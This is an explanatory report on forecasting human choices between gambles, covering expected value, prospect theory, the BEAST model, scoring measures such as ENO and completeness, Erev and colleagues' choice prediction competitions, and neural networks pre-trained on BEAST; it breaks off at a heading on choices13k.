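# Predicting human choices without modelling planning

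## What it means to predict a choice without planning it

Economists, psychologists and computer scientists try to forecast what people will choose, whether between gambles, retirement dates or chess moves. In this report, the chooser is the person making the choice, and the predictor is the model or program that forecasts it. The oldest kind of predictor starts with the chooser's goal, works out which option serves it best, and forecasts that the chooser will take that option. Ho and Griffiths (2021), in *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models*, say that a large advantage of this method is that it applies anywhere. Once a modeller knows what outcomes are worth to a person, they can calculate a forecast for a new situation. However, people do not reliably choose what serves them best. They are bounded choosers, with limited time, memory and computation, and since the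 1970s psychologists have catalogued how their choices depart from the calculated best.

Predicting a choice takes less computation if the predictor doesn't search for the best option. Instead, it can apply a few behavioural rules or learn from records of past choices what people tend to do. Many of the most accurate forecasts of human choice now come from such predictors, but they may still need some account of what the chooser wants. "No planning" can mean several different things, and the usual scores are easy to misread.

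### The value of an option

In a simple example, a person chooses between 3 points for sure and a gamble that pays 4 points with probability 0.8 and nothing otherwise. The expected value of an option is its average payoff, with each outcome weighted by its probability. The gamble has an expected value of 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 points, compared with 3 for the sure option, so someone who cares only about the average payoff takes the gamble.

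Many sensible people would choose a sure 3 over an 80% chance of 4. Expected utility theory, which von Neumann and Morgenstern put in its modern form in the 1940s, allows for this by replacing each payoff x with its worth to the chooser, u(x), before averaging. If u(x) is the square root of x, the gamble is worth 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 and the sure 3 is worth about 1.73, so the chooser takes the sure 3. More generally, if u(x) is x raised to a power α, the chooser prefers the sure 3 when α is below about 0.78.

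Prospect theory, which Kahneman and Tversky published in 1979, transforms probabilities as well as payoffs. In *A Choice Prediction Competition*, Erev, Ert and colleagues (2010) estimated a version of it from students' choices. In that version, a probability of 0.8 has a weight of only about 0.68, so the gamble has a value of 2.32 and the sure thing 2.66.

All of these theories reduce each option to one number and compare the numbers. None of them models planning, and a single gamble has no later choices to plan for.

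### How much optimisation a predictor contains

Some predictors have no optimisation machinery, meaning no parts that search for the choice that best serves the chooser's goal. One might forecast that people will repeat their last choice. Another might look up what share of earlier people took the gamble and forecast the same share. The lookup doesn't use the payoffs, so it would work equally well for a choice between colours.

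The next group of predictors values each option once and compares the results. It includes expected value, expected utility, prospect theory and BEAST (Best Estimate and Sampling Tools), a behavioural model that adds a few mental samples of the outcomes to an estimate of expected value. *How Many Mechanisms?* (2026) describes each option's value in BEAST as starting from that estimate, which the samples and some random noise then push up or down. A model can therefore value options without planning, as BEAST depends on estimates of what the options are worth but does not search through future moves.

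Planning means working out the consequences of sequences of actions, or of other people's replies, before choosing. It becomes necessary if the chooser faces the same choice twice and wins a prize only when the total reaches 6 points. A chooser who compares expected values one round at a time gambles both times and wins the prize only if both gambles pay off, which has probability 0.64. Thinking through both rounds would lead them to take the sure 3 twice and win for certain. The one-step comparison fails because the value of the first choice depends on the second.

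Other people can have the same effect. Suppose two players choose at the same time between a sure 3 and a gamble with an expected value of 3.2. If both take the gamble, each gets only half of any win, so its expected value drops to 1.6. A player who expects the other to choose at random values the gamble at 2.4 and takes the sure 3. A player who expects the other to reason this way takes the gamble. One more round of reasoning leads back to the sure 3. Models that assign people a limited number of such rounds contain more optimisation than a one-step comparison and less than a full solution. The full solution here is an equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither player can improve on alone. In the equilibrium where both players behave alike, each takes the gamble one time in eight, which makes the two options worth the same.

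### Random choice

Faced with the original gamble, some people take it and some do not, and the same person may switch from one day to the next. A predictor that names a single winner cannot represent this. The usual repair is the softmax rule, which turns values into probabilities:

P(gamble) = 1 / (1 + e^(−λ × (value of gamble − value of sure thing)))

The parameter λ sets how sharply choices respond to the difference in value. Here the difference in expected value is 0.2. The rule predicts an even split when λ = 0, 73% taking the gamble when λ = 5, and 98% when λ = 20. The stochastic version of prospect theory that Erev and colleagues used in 2010 also divides the sensitivity by a measure of how far apart the payoffs lie. With their estimates, it predicts that about 38% of people would take the 4-point gamble, though this figure is calculated from the model, not observed.

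Letting a predictor give probabilities can reduce its error even when it already picks the majority choice in every problem. Suppose 75% of people choose the risky option in one problem and 100% choose it in another. A predictor that can only answer "risky" or "safe" does best by answering "risky" for both, but Erev and colleagues point out that its average squared error is still about 0.031, whereas a probabilistic predictor could reach zero.

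### What "cheap" means

A predictor can take little computation to run but still be expensive to build, and the first expense is usually data. Bourgin, Peterson and colleagues (2019) note in *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions* that participants must be paid, and that people vary so much that each problem needs many participants for a stable average choice. General-purpose learning methods need more of this data than a psychological theory does because they have few built-in assumptions about people.

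Building and training a model also takes work. *Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning* (2019) reports a survey, taken after the 2018 choice prediction competition, in which 29 respondents said they had spent an average of 66 hours developing a model, with a very wide spread. Bourgin and colleagues searched roughly 20,000 configurations before settling on one network. Once trained, such a network produces a forecast in a single pass.

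BEAST, by contrast, has only a handful of parameters, but it forecasts by simulation. *How Many Mechanisms?* runs 1,500 simulated people through 25 rounds of each problem, or 37,500 simulated choices for one set of forecasts. None of this simulation is planning. The computation a planner needs grows with the horizon. In the two-option gamble, there are 4 possible sequences of choices over two rounds and more than a million over twenty, although a planner can take shortcuts when different sequences lead to the same total.

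Requiring a readable rule makes it harder to find one that fits people's choices. Reichman, Peterson and Griffiths (2024), in *Machine Learning for Modeling Human Decisions*, consider a chooser who accepts an option when it has enough of the attributes that matter, such as a car being electric, white or below some price. Finding a rule that marks each attribute as "matters" or "does not matter" and fits the choices is NP-hard, meaning that nobody knows an efficient general method. If the rule can instead give each attribute any real number as a weight, standard methods quickly find one that fits well. That rule can forecast as accurately as needed, but its weights don't identify the attributes that drove the choice. A good forecast is therefore weak evidence about how the chooser decided.

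### Scoring a predictor

Suppose 20 people face the gamble and 7 take it, a rate of 0.35. A forecast of 0.38 has a squared error of 0.0009, while a forecast of 1, made because the gamble has the higher expected value, has a squared error of 0.4225. The mean squared error (MSE) is the average of these errors over many choice problems. Researchers compute it on held-out data, which are choices they did not use to fit the model, because a flexible model can match the choices it was fitted to without learning anything general.

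Negative log-likelihood scores predictions of individual choices. It is the sum, over people, of the negative logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to what each person did. Lower is better. The forecast of 0.38 scores 0.649 per person, and a coin flip scores 0.693. A forecast of 1 scores infinity because it gives zero probability to what 13 people did. The ideal forecast of 0.35 still scores 0.647, because a single probability for the problem can't distinguish the 7 people who chose one option from the 13 who chose the other.

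That minimum error is the noise ceiling, the best score any predictor could get with the same information. A raw error is hard to interpret without it, and two measures take it into account.

The **equivalent number of observations (ENO)** is the number of people an experimenter would have to watch before their average choice predicted the next person's choice as well as the model does. Let s² be the variance between people on the same problem. The average of m people predicts the next person with an expected squared error of s² + s²/m, where s² comes from the variation between people and s²/m from the error in the average. A model whose forecast lies a distance b from the true rate has an expected squared error of s² + b². The two errors are equal when m = s²/b², which is the model's ENO.

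Nobody observes b directly. What researchers have is the MSE between the forecast and the rate among the N people they tested, and that rate itself scatters around the truth with variance s²/N. The expected MSE is therefore b² + s²/N, which gives

ENO = s² / (MSE − s²/N)

The published results of the 2010 competition fit this. For one-shot choices between described options, s² was 0.1636 and N was 20. Prospect theory without random choice had an MSE of 0.0837, and its ENO was 2.16. The softmax variant had an MSE of 0.0102 and an ENO of 80.99. Yet the two forecast the majority choice almost equally often, on 93% and 95% of the problems. (The paper's own conversion between its two error measures prints a factor of 20/19 where the derivation needs 19/20; the printed factor would put the second ENO below 9.)

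ENO becomes sensitive to small changes in error near the performance ceiling. If the variant's MSE had been 0.0112 instead of 0.0102, its ENO would have dropped from 81 to 54. ENO also depends on the people as much as on the model. When everyone behaves alike, one observation is very informative, so even a good model gets a low ENO.

Erev, Roth and colleagues (2007), in *Learning and equilibrium as useful approximations*, introduced the ENO measure to compare a full solution with simpler rules. Each pair of people played one of 40 randomly drawn games 500 times, and in every round each player chose between two actions for a chance at 4 cents. The researchers estimated parameters on 30 of the games and tested forecasts on the other 10. For the first 100 rounds the equilibrium had an ENO of 0.74, so the choices of a single other pair would have given a better forecast. A simple reinforcement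 model reached 37.4. It keeps a running value for each action, moves the value of the chosen action a quarter of the way towards the latest payoff, and applies softmax to the values. It contains no model of the opponent. People moved closer to the equilibrium with experience, but its ENO was still only 1.36 in the last 100 rounds, while the reinforcement model's had fallen to 12.7.

**Completeness.** Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring the Completeness of Economic Models*, define it as the fraction of the predictable variation that a model captures:

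completeness = (naive error − model's error) / (naive error − best achievable error)

With errors of 0.25 for a naive guess, 0.10 for the model and 0.05 for the best possible predictor, the model's completeness is 0.15/0.20, or 75%. An earlier version of the work, *Measuring the Completeness of Theories* (2019), applied the formula to 8,906 valuations of 50 lotteries by 179 students in Zurich, with expected value as the naive guess.

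| Predictor | Mean squared error | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value (naive guess) | 103.81 | 0% |
| Expected utility | 99.67 | 11% |
| Cumulative prospect theory | 67.38 | 95% |
| Lookup table | 65.58 | 100% |

An error of 67 is close to the best available, as the last row shows. The lookup table that sets this limit predicts, for each lottery, the average answer that other students gave. It is the most accurate predictor listed, and it contains no optimisation or valuation.

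Estimating the ceiling with a lookup table requires many answers to the same problem, so the method is little use for chess positions that occur once. The 95% figure comes from these two-outcome lotteries and may not hold for more complex ones. A high figure also doesn't show that a theory is right, because a flexible enough formula can fit almost anything. For that reason, *Theory as data compression* (2026) pairs completeness with restrictiveness, which measures how badly a model fits artificial data. *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (2026) argues against scoring a theory only at its best-fitting parameters and proposes a measure that also penalizes a theory for the poor forecasts it allows.

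### Why a cheap predictor might do well

In the two-round game with a target of 6 points, a predictor with no planning built into it might correctly forecast that most people take the sure 3 twice. People may plan little and take sure things out of habit. They may instead plan, and their planning may leave a regularity in their choices that the predictor can learn without repeating the calculation. Or, if the predictor is a large neural network, it may have learned to do the calculation internally, so the planning is still there but hidden.

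All of these produce the same score on the same data, but their results differ when the problem changes. If the target rises to 8, which only two winning gambles can reach, choosers with a habit keep taking the 3, and the old forecast still holds. Choosers who plan switch to the gamble. A predictor that only learned the old regularity then fails, while one that works out the consequences predicts the switch.

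## The choice prediction competitions of 2010, 2015 and 2018

Researchers can usually find a model that fits choices they have already seen, so entrants in a choice prediction competition must finish their models before the organisers publish the choices that decide the winner. Ido Erev, who studies decision making at the Technion in Israel, and several colleagues have published the results of three of these competitions, all about choices between gambles.

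The organisers first pay people to choose between gambles in a set of training problems. They publish the problems, the share of people who chose each option, and a baseline model. Each competing team then submits a program that predicts the choice rate from a problem's payoffs and probabilities. The organisers also draw new problems from the same random generator and give them to new people from the same student population. The program with the lowest mean squared error on the new problems wins, and its developers become co-authors of the paper.

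The format also removes a bias from comparisons between models. Researchers who propose a model usually choose which models to compare it with and how much effort to put into tuning them. In a competition, each model has a developer who wants it to win.

### Description and experience, 2010

Erev and colleagues ran their first competitions in 2008 and published the results in 2010. Every problem offered a choice between a sure payoff and a gamble with two possible outcomes. The three contests each had 60 training problems and 60 test problems, and 14 teams entered.

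The contests differed in how people learned about the gambles. In one, students read the payoffs and probabilities and chose once. In another, they saw two buttons with no description, pressed them as often as they liked to see the outcomes, and then made one choice that counted. In the third, they faced each problem 100 times and learned from the outcomes.

These conditions led to very different choices. One problem offered either a sure loss of 4.6 shekels or a gamble with a 10% chance of winning 2 and a 90% chance of losing 5.7. Among students who read the description, 65% gambled, compared with 20% after sampling and 11% over 100 repeated choices. Small samples can explain the drop. Someone who tries the gamble four times has a 66% chance of never seeing the win (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66), in which case the gamble looks like a certain loss of 5.7.

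No single kind of model predicted best in all three contests. A version of prospect theory with random choice best predicted choices from description. Models in which people rely on small samples of what they have seen best predicted choices from experience.

That leaves it unclear which model to use when people have both a description and some experience. For example, a driver whose car records their driving for a safety scheme knows the rewards and also experiences them day by day. Alvin Roth, an economist who co-organised the 2010 competition, had joked that researchers who explain such effects should print a toll-free phone number in their papers and answer questions about when their model applies.

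### Fourteen anomalies in one experiment

Erev, Ert and colleagues tried to cover both situations with one model in *From Anomalies to Forecasts*, their 2017 paper on the second competition. They started from 14 known anomalies, patterns of choice that depart from picking the option with the highest expected value. Other researchers had found these anomalies in different experiments and explained them with different models.

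The organisers put all 14 into one format. Each student faced 30 problems and made 25 choices in each. For the first five choices, the student saw only a description of the two options. After the sixth choice and every later one, the screen also showed what both options had paid. At the end, the organisers picked one choice at random and paid its outcome in real money, plus a fee for taking part.

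The table gives the anomalies with the rates the organisers found. The first ten appear in choices without feedback and the last four in choices with feedback.

| Anomaly | Choice problem and result |
|---|---|
| Certainty effect (Allais paradox) | Sure 3, or 80% chance of 4: 42% gamble. 25% chance of 3, or 20% chance of 4: 61% take the 4-point gamble |
| Reflection effect | Sure loss of 3, or 80% chance of losing 4: 49% gamble, against 42% with gains |
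| Overweighting of rare events | Sure 2, or 1% chance of 101 and otherwise 1: 55% gamble |
| Loss aversion | Nothing, or an even chance of winning or losing 50: 34% gamble |
| St Petersburg paradox | Sure 9, or a coin-tossing game worth 9 on average: 38% gamble |
| Ambiguity aversion (Ellsberg paradox) | 50% chance of 10, or an unknown chance of 10: 37% take the unknown chance |
| No loss aversion at low stakes | Nothing, or an even chance of winning or losing 1: 49% gamble |
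| Break-even effect | Sure loss of 1, or an even chance of losing 2 or nothing: 58% gamble. With every payoff 1 lower: 48% |
| Get-something effect | Sure 1, or an even chance of 2 or nothing: 35% gamble. With every payoff 1 higher: 41% |
| Splitting effect | Sure 16, or 40% chance of 50 and otherwise 1: 49.9% gamble. With the 50 split into 44, 48 and 50: 50.4% |
| Underweighting of rare events | Sure 1, or 5% chance of 20: 29% gamble by the last five choices |
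| Reversed reflection effect | Sure 3, or 80% chance of 4: 60% gamble. The same with losses: 40% |
| Payoff variability effect | Sure 2 or sure 3: everyone takes the 3. 6 on heads or 9 on tails: 84% bet on tails |
| Correlation effect | 6 on heads or 8 on heads: 98% take the 8, against the 84% above who take the 9 |

Most of these effects were smaller than in the original studies. When Kahneman and Tversky offered a choice between a sure 3,000 and an 80% chance of 4,000, 20% chose the gamble, compared with 42% here. The splitting effect was so small that it could easily be due to chance.

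Some of the anomalies are opposites. Without feedback, people act as if rare events were more likely than they are, and with feedback they act as if rare events were less likely. Feedback had this effect even though the students had already read the gambles' probabilities, so it gave them no new information about the gambles. In the 4-or-3 problem, the share who gambled rose from 42% in the first five choices to 57% in the next five and 65% in the last five.

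A model built only on famous anomalies might fail on ordinary gambles, so the organisers added 60 randomly generated problems to the first 30. In the 46 random problems that had stated probabilities and unequal expected values, students chose the option with the higher expected value 64% of the time before feedback and 67% after it. Feedback helped most when that option was also the one that usually paid more, and could hurt otherwise. In one problem, students chose between a sure 29 and a gamble that paid between 31 and 35 four times out of five and 6 otherwise. The gamble averaged only 27.6, but feedback moved students towards it. Erev and colleagues read this as an effort to avoid immediate regret, the regret of seeing that the other option has just paid more.

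### How BEAST makes a choice

The baseline model for 2015 was BEAST, which adds three quantities together for each simulated chooser. With option A as the sure thing and option B as the gamble, the chooser takes A when

(V_A − V_B) + (S_A − S_B) + e > 0

Here V is the estimated value of an option, S is the average of a few mental samples from it, and e is random noise.

**The value estimate.** When the chooser knows the probabilities, V is simply the expected value, with none of prospect theory's transformations. When the gamble's probabilities are unknown, BEAST uses a pessimistic guess:

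V_B = (1 − φ) × (U_B + V_A) / 2 + φ × (worst payoff of B)

U_B is the average payoff of B if all its outcomes were equally likely, and φ measures the person's dislike of ambiguity. Suppose A is a 10% chance of 10 and B is an unknown chance of 10. With φ = 0.05, V_B = 0.95 × (5 + 1) / 2 + 0 = 2.85, which is above A's value of 1. In the experiment, 82% of choices before feedback were for B. Each round of feedback moves the estimate towards what B really pays.

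Each simulated person draws between one and three samples, and each sample gives one imagined payoff for each option. A sample comes from one of four "sampling tools", which represent different tendencies in how people think about gambles. Most tools use a random percentile between 0 and 1. In the 4-or-3 problem, the gamble pays 0 at percentiles up to 0.2 and 4 above that.

| Sampling tool | How it produces a payoff | Result in the 4-or-3 problem (sure thing, gamble) |
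|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | Draws from the true probabilities, or from past rounds once there is feedback | (3, 4) 80% of the time, otherwise (3, 0) |
| Uniform | Treats all possible payoffs as equally likely | (3, 4) or (3, 0), half the time each |
| Contingent pessimism | Takes the worst payoff of each option | (3, 0) always |
| Sign | Draws like the unbiased tool, but turns every gain into the same large gain and every loss into the same large loss | (4, 4) 80% of the time, otherwise (4, 0) |

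The pessimistic tool works this way only if a gain is possible and the two worst payoffs are not too similar. Otherwise it picks payoffs at random, like the uniform tool. The requirement that a gain be possible lets BEAST reproduce the reflection effect, because when all the payoffs are losses or zero, the pessimism disappears and the model predicts more risk-taking.

**Feedback.** The last three tools in the table are biased, and the chance that a sample comes from one of them is

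β / (β + 1 + t^θ)

where t is the number of rounds of feedback so far, β is the person's initial tendency towards the biased tools, and θ is how strongly they respond to feedback. With β = 1 and θ = 0.5, the chance is 50% before feedback, 33% after one round and 16% after 19 rounds. Feedback therefore shifts people towards the unbiased tool. A small unbiased sample usually misses rare events and favours the option that pays more on most rounds, so this one change reproduces the anomalies that appear with experience.

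The error e comes from a normal distribution with mean zero and a spread that differs from person to person. The model sets e to zero when one option is plainly better, as with a sure 3 against a sure 2.

BEAST has six parameters, and each sets the upper limit of a range from which every simulated person gets their own value. The organisers searched for the limits that gave the lowest error on the 90 published problems while reproducing all 14 anomalies. The limits they chose allowed up to three samples and a noise spread of up to 7 points, and gave an MSE of 0.0073. Only four of the parameters matter for a described gamble without feedback.

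Results from two problems show why they added the tendencies to expected value instead of letting a single rule decide. The first problem offered a sure 19 or a gamble with a 90% chance of 20 and otherwise a loss of 20. The second offered a sure 13 or a gamble with a 60% chance of 50 and otherwise a loss of 45. A rule of choosing whatever usually pays more favours the gamble in both, but after feedback people chose it 21% of the time in the first problem and 50% in the second. The gamble is worth 3 points less than the sure option on average in the first problem and only 1 point less in the second, so people seem to weigh the tendency to choose what usually pays more against how much they lose on average by following it.

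### The 4-or-3 gamble in BEAST

In one example, a simulated person draws three samples, with β = 1, θ = 0.5 and a noise spread of 3.5. The value estimate is 3 for the sure thing and 3.2 for the gamble.

For the first sample, the person uses the unbiased tool and draws a percentile of 0.6, so the gamble pays 4. The second sample uses the uniform tool, where 0 and 4 are equally likely. The percentile of 0.3 falls in the lower half, so the gamble pays 0. The third sample uses the pessimistic tool, which also gives 0. The samples average 3 for the sure thing and 4/3 ≈ 1.33 for the gamble, a difference of 1.67 in favour of the sure thing.

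The total before noise is −0.2 + 1.67 = 1.47. If the noise is −1, the total stays positive and the person takes the sure 3. If the noise is −2, the total falls to −0.53 and the person gambles. The same person can choose differently the next time because both the samples and the noise change.

Over many repetitions, the equations imply that this person gambles about 45% of the time before feedback and about 51% by the last round. The real students went from 42% to 65%. The simulated person's rate rises less than the students' did, partly because this amount of noise hides much of the effect. The full forecast averages over many simulated people, some with much less noise.

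Each choice requires only a sum and at most three samples, with no planning. The 2015 results suggest that the value estimate in that sum matters a great deal.

### The 2015 ranking

Fifty-three teams registered and 25 submitted a model. Besides predicting well, a model had to reproduce all 14 anomalies and come with a short description in words. Four entries failed to reproduce an anomaly, and the organisers ranked the other 21. The test used 60 new random problems and 160 new students, bringing the total to 150 problems.

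Fourteen of the 25 entries were variants of BEAST, three were variants of prospect theory whose parameters changed with the situation, and one simulated memories of past outcomes. The other seven used machine learning or similar statistical methods.

The top 12 submissions were all variants of BEAST. The winner, by Doron Cohen and Oded Cohen, had an MSE of 0.0089 and an ENO of 13.51, compared with 0.0098 and 12.07 for the baseline BEAST. It added a tendency to avoid complicated gambles when the payoffs are far apart. One test problem offered a choice between a sure loss of 8 and a gamble that lost 18 four times out of five and otherwise won one of seven prizes close to 80. The gamble was worth 1.6 on average, nearly 10 points better than the sure loss, but students chose it only a little more than half the time.

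Erev and colleagues resampled the 60 test problems many times to see how much the scores depended on which problems were drawn. Twelve other entries were not significantly worse than the winner, so the order at the top is uncertain, and the features these 13 models share are more informative than their ranking. In all of them, predicted choices depend strongly on expected value, are pulled towards the option that usually pays more, and show some further bias such as pessimism. An expected utility model with random choice, which the organisers added as a benchmark, had an MSE of 0.0183, about twice the winner's.

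Machine learning had mixed results. Four of the seven statistical entries took the last four places among all 25, but two others finished 13th and 14th and were not significantly worse than the winner. Those two used psychological ideas as inputs.

The organisers tested this explanation with a random forest, a standard algorithm that averages the forecasts of many decision trees. When they gave it only the numbers that define each problem, it would have finished last. When they gave it 13 quantities based on the ideas in BEAST, its error matched BEAST's. Removing either the quantities related to expected value or those related to regret made its forecasts much worse. Removing any one of the other three tendencies made little difference, but removing all three together made a larger one.

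The random forest probably predicted poorly from the raw numbers because a decision tree splits on one input at a time, whereas expected value multiplies payoffs by probabilities. Ninety problems are very few examples from which to learn that multiplication. The psychological inputs supplied the result directly, and every simple economic model starts with it. The forest's poor predictions from the raw numbers are therefore weak evidence about what machine learning could do with more data.

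### Theory inside a learning algorithm, 2018

The third competition used 210 training problems, 150 from 2015 and 60 new ones, and tested entries on another 60. Both options could now have up to ten outcomes. In total, 926 people made 694,500 choices across the 270 problems. The organisers kept the test problems secret until a day after the deadline. Entrants then ran the programs they had already submitted, and the organisers checked the code of the top ten.

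The two baseline models this time were an updated BEAST and Psychological Forest. Psychological Forest is a random forest whose inputs are the numbers defining the problem, BEAST's forecast, and 13 quantities derived from the six mechanisms that make up BEAST.

*Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning* distinguishes between "insights", single tendencies such as loss aversion, and "foresights", the forecasts of a complete model. A 1972 study gave reason to doubt that foresights would help. Pathologists rated features of biopsies from patients with Hodgkin's disease and estimated how long each patient would survive. A statistical formula that combined the ratings was much more accurate than the pathologists' estimates, and adding their estimates to the formula didn't always improve it. By analogy, an algorithm that already has the separate ideas in BEAST might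 not need BEAST's way of combining them.

Forty-six teams registered and 20 submitted models. All but one used some behavioural theory. The seven that combined theory with machine learning all used both insights and the forecasts of BEAST or a close variant.

The winning team, which included David Bourgin and Joshua Peterson, kept the inputs of Psychological Forest but replaced the random forest with gradient boosting. This method builds decision trees one after another, each correcting some of the error left by the earlier trees. *Predicting human decisions with behavioural theories and machine learning* (Plonsky, Apel and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of the 2019 paper, calls the model BEAST-GB and reports that it also outperforms neural networks on larger data sets.

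| Entry | Place | ENO |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient boosting with BEAST's forecast and ideas (BEAST-GB) | 1st | 23.7 |
| Best entry without machine learning, based heavily on BEAST | 2nd | 22.7 |
| The only entry without behavioural theory | 16th | 15.2 |

When the organisers resampled the test problems, the difference in error between the first two was too small to say which is better, and 14 entries were not significantly worse than the winner. The entry without theory was significantly worse, though predicting as well as the average of 15 people is a respectable result from 210 examples.

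Machine learning on top of BEAST therefore brought a small improvement at most. The winner's forecasts had a correlation of 0.963 with BEAST's, so the gradient boosting mostly made small corrections to them. Because the forecasts are so similar, a user can explain most of the winner's by looking at expected value and the chance of regret in BEAST, even though the winner has 38 inputs and too many trees to interpret directly.

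After the competition, the organisers retrained the two hybrid models with parts removed. They trained both algorithms first on only the separate ideas behind BEAST, and then on BEAST's forecast and the numbers defining the problem, without the ideas. Every version predicted worse than the full model, some of them much worse. At least with 210 training problems, the algorithms could not learn how the tendencies combine, and BEAST's forecast did not contain everything useful in the ideas behind it.

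The organisers repeated the procedure on two older data sets from simple games in which one player moves after another. They took a descriptive model from an earlier competition, separated it into its component ideas, and gave a random forest those ideas and the model's forecast as inputs. The random forest predicted better than the descriptive model on both data sets, and on one it beat every model entered in the original competition. Unlike gambles, these games include another person's response, but the test compared ways of using a descriptive model and did not test planning.

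### Prospect theory and the priority heuristic as predictors

BEAST has an advantage over prospect theory when people get feedback, because prospect theory was made for described gambles. The organisers therefore compared BEAST with four rival predictors on choices without feedback, using only gambles with known probabilities. They fitted each rival to 182 training problems and tested it on 48 others. BEAST kept the parameters they had fitted to the whole training set, which included choices with feedback and with unknown probabilities.

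Two of the competing models were versions of prospect theory, one with partly random choices and one that always picks the option with the higher value. Another was decision by sampling, in which a payoff's worth depends on how it ranks among other amounts that come to mind.

The simplest was the priority heuristic, which Brandstätter, Gigerenzer and Hertwig proposed in 2006. A chooser who follows it compares payoffs and probabilities separately and never multiplies them. For gains, they first compare the worst payoffs of the two options. If these differ by at least a tenth of the largest payoff, they take the option with the better worst payoff. Otherwise they compare the probabilities of the worst payoffs, and if these differ by at least 10 percentage points, they take the option whose worst payoff is less likely. If neither difference is large enough, they take the option with the larger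 best payoff.

In the 4-or-3 problem, the worst payoffs are 3 and 0. The difference of 3 is more than a tenth of 4, so the chooser takes the sure 3. The second problem of the certainty effect offers a 25% chance of 3 or a 20% chance of 4, so both worst payoffs are 0. The probabilities of getting 0, 75% and 80%, are too close to decide the choice, so the chooser compares the best payoffs and takes the gamble on 4. The heuristic therefore reproduces the Allais paradox with one comparison in the first problem and three in the second, and it agrees with the majority in both.

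The results on the 48 test problems are very different. The organisers used the model as an input by giving its forecast to a random forest, along with the numbers defining the problem.

| Predictor | MSE on its own | ENO on its own | ENO as an input |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEAST | 0.0100 | 15.24 | 16.75 |
| Prospect theory with random choice | 0.0198 | 7.24 | 7.57 |
| Decision by sampling | 0.0434 | 3.20 | 4.51 |
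| Prospect theory without random choice | 0.1406 | 0.97 | 6.13 |
| Priority heuristic | 0.2378 | 0.57 | 3.72 |

The priority heuristic has an ENO of 0.57, so it predicts the next person's choice less accurately than one other person's choice would. It also does worse than answering 50% for every problem. The heuristic's MSE is 0.2378. Always answering 50% would have an MSE that high only if nearly everyone chose the same option in nearly every problem, and people were much more divided than that.

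Much of this error comes from the heuristic's all-or-nothing predictions. It predicts that nobody will gamble in the 4-or-3 problem, where 42% did, and that everyone will take the 4-point gamble in the second problem, where 61% did. The squared errors are 0.18 and 0.15, although the heuristic picked the more popular option both times. Prospect theory also makes all-or-nothing predictions, and adding random choice reduces its error by a factor of seven.

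The organisers did not test a version of the priority heuristic with random choice, so its score on its own overstates how much accuracy a simple model loses. The last column is a fairer test, because the random forest can turn a yes-or-no answer into a probability. The priority heuristic still comes last, which suggests that its comparisons discard information that the other models use. Both the heuristic and BEAST need little computation compared with planning, but BEAST keeps the expected value and adjusts it.

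The version of prospect theory with random choice had an ENO of about 81 in the 2010 competition, where people chose once between a sure payoff and a gamble with two outcomes. In 2018, people made five choices in a row and some gambles had up to ten outcomes. The 2010 and 2018 scores are therefore not directly comparable. Still, prospect theory went from being the best kind of model for described gambles to having twice the error of BEAST, and its rank seems to depend on which gambles the test includes.

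The organisers' explanation is that prospect theory describes people who understand and believe the probabilities they read, whereas BEAST grew out of research on how people and animals learn from outcomes. They suggest that learning from outcomes is more common in life, so models based on it predict better even without feedback. The comparison can't establish this, because the models also differ in other ways, including how they treat noise. The organisers also developed BEAST themselves, for a space of problems they had designed. The open competition and secret test problems reduce the risk that they favoured their own model, but do not show how it would do on very different gambles.

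### What the competitions left out

People had no reason to plan in these experiments. The organisers paid for one randomly chosen round, so a student could not offset a loss in one round with a safe choice in the next, or build towards a total. The feedback covered both options, so students also had no reason to try an option just to learn about it. To earn as much as possible, they could treat every round as a separate choice. The competitions therefore provide a lot of evidence about how to value a single option, but none about whether a predictor needs to look ahead when the chooser does.

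The main ranking also used only group averages. If 42% of choices go to the gamble, it could be that everyone gambles 42% of the time, or that 42% of people always gamble and the rest never do, and a model can score equally well either way. In the 2015 data, students repeated their previous choice 87% of the time before feedback and 83% with it, but BEAST predicted less than 65%. Erev and colleagues point out that they could reduce this excess switching by letting each of BEAST's simulated people keep the same samples from one round to the next, which wouldn't change the average forecasts or BEAST's place in the ranking.

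The 2018 competition had a separate track for predicting the choices of specific people. Entrants knew how each person had chosen in some problems and had to predict that person's choices in others. Evan Carter and James Cavanagh won this track. Entrants in this track had far more relevant data because they could see how other people had chosen in the same problems, whereas entrants in the main track had to predict choices between gambles that nobody in the training data had faced.

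Nearly all participants were students at two Israeli universities, and they earned about 11 dollars on average. The test problems were new, but the participants and stakes were similar to those in the training data.

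## Neural networks trained on thousands of gambles

Entrants in the 2018 competition had 210 problems to learn from, and the only entry without behavioural theory finished sixteenth out of twenty. The theory may contain something about people that an algorithm cannot learn from data, or 210 problems may be too few to learn it from. Several members of the winning team tested the second explanation. They first worked out how to train a neural network on so little data, then collected about sixty times as much.

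### Pre-training on a theory

A neural network passes its inputs through layers of units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds them up, and passes on a transformed total. Training changes the weights in small steps until the network's forecasts come close to the recorded choices. A fully connected network for gambles can have around 100,000 weights, but the 2015 competition published only 450 choice rates to train on, from five blocks of choices in each of 90 problems. A network that large can reproduce all of those rates, including their chance variation, and still forecast new problems badly.

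Bourgin and colleagues' network received only the 12 numbers that describe a problem. Its mean squared error on the 2015 test problems was 0.0739, about seven and a half times BEAST's. Three other standard algorithms had errors above 0.05.

To get around this, they first trained the network to reproduce BEAST's forecasts on about 100,000 new problems drawn from the 2015 competition's generator. This required no participants. They then continued training on the 90 problems with real human choices, making each adjustment about a thousandth of the usual size so that the weights stayed close to the values learned from BEAST. They call the BEAST-trained starting point a **cognitive model prior**.

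| Predictor | MSE on the 2015 test problems |
|---|---|
| Neural network, problem numbers only | 0.0739 |
| BEAST | 0.0099 |
| Combination of algorithms using BEAST's forecast and ideas | 0.0070 |
| Neural network pre-trained on BEAST | 0.0053 |

The finished network needs neither BEAST nor hand-made inputs to forecast a new problem. On the 2018 test problems the same method reached 0.0048, against 0.0057 for the competition winner and 0.0070 for BEAST. (The paper gives the improvement over BEAST as 16%. It is 31%, and 16% is the improvement over the winner.)

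These scores came after the organisers had published the test choices, so they are weaker evidence than a result from the competition itself. Bourgin and colleagues warn that researchers tend to tune their models to a public test set over time. They also drew many random samples of 210 problems from a larger data set and found that BEAST's error varied widely between samples.

### choices13k

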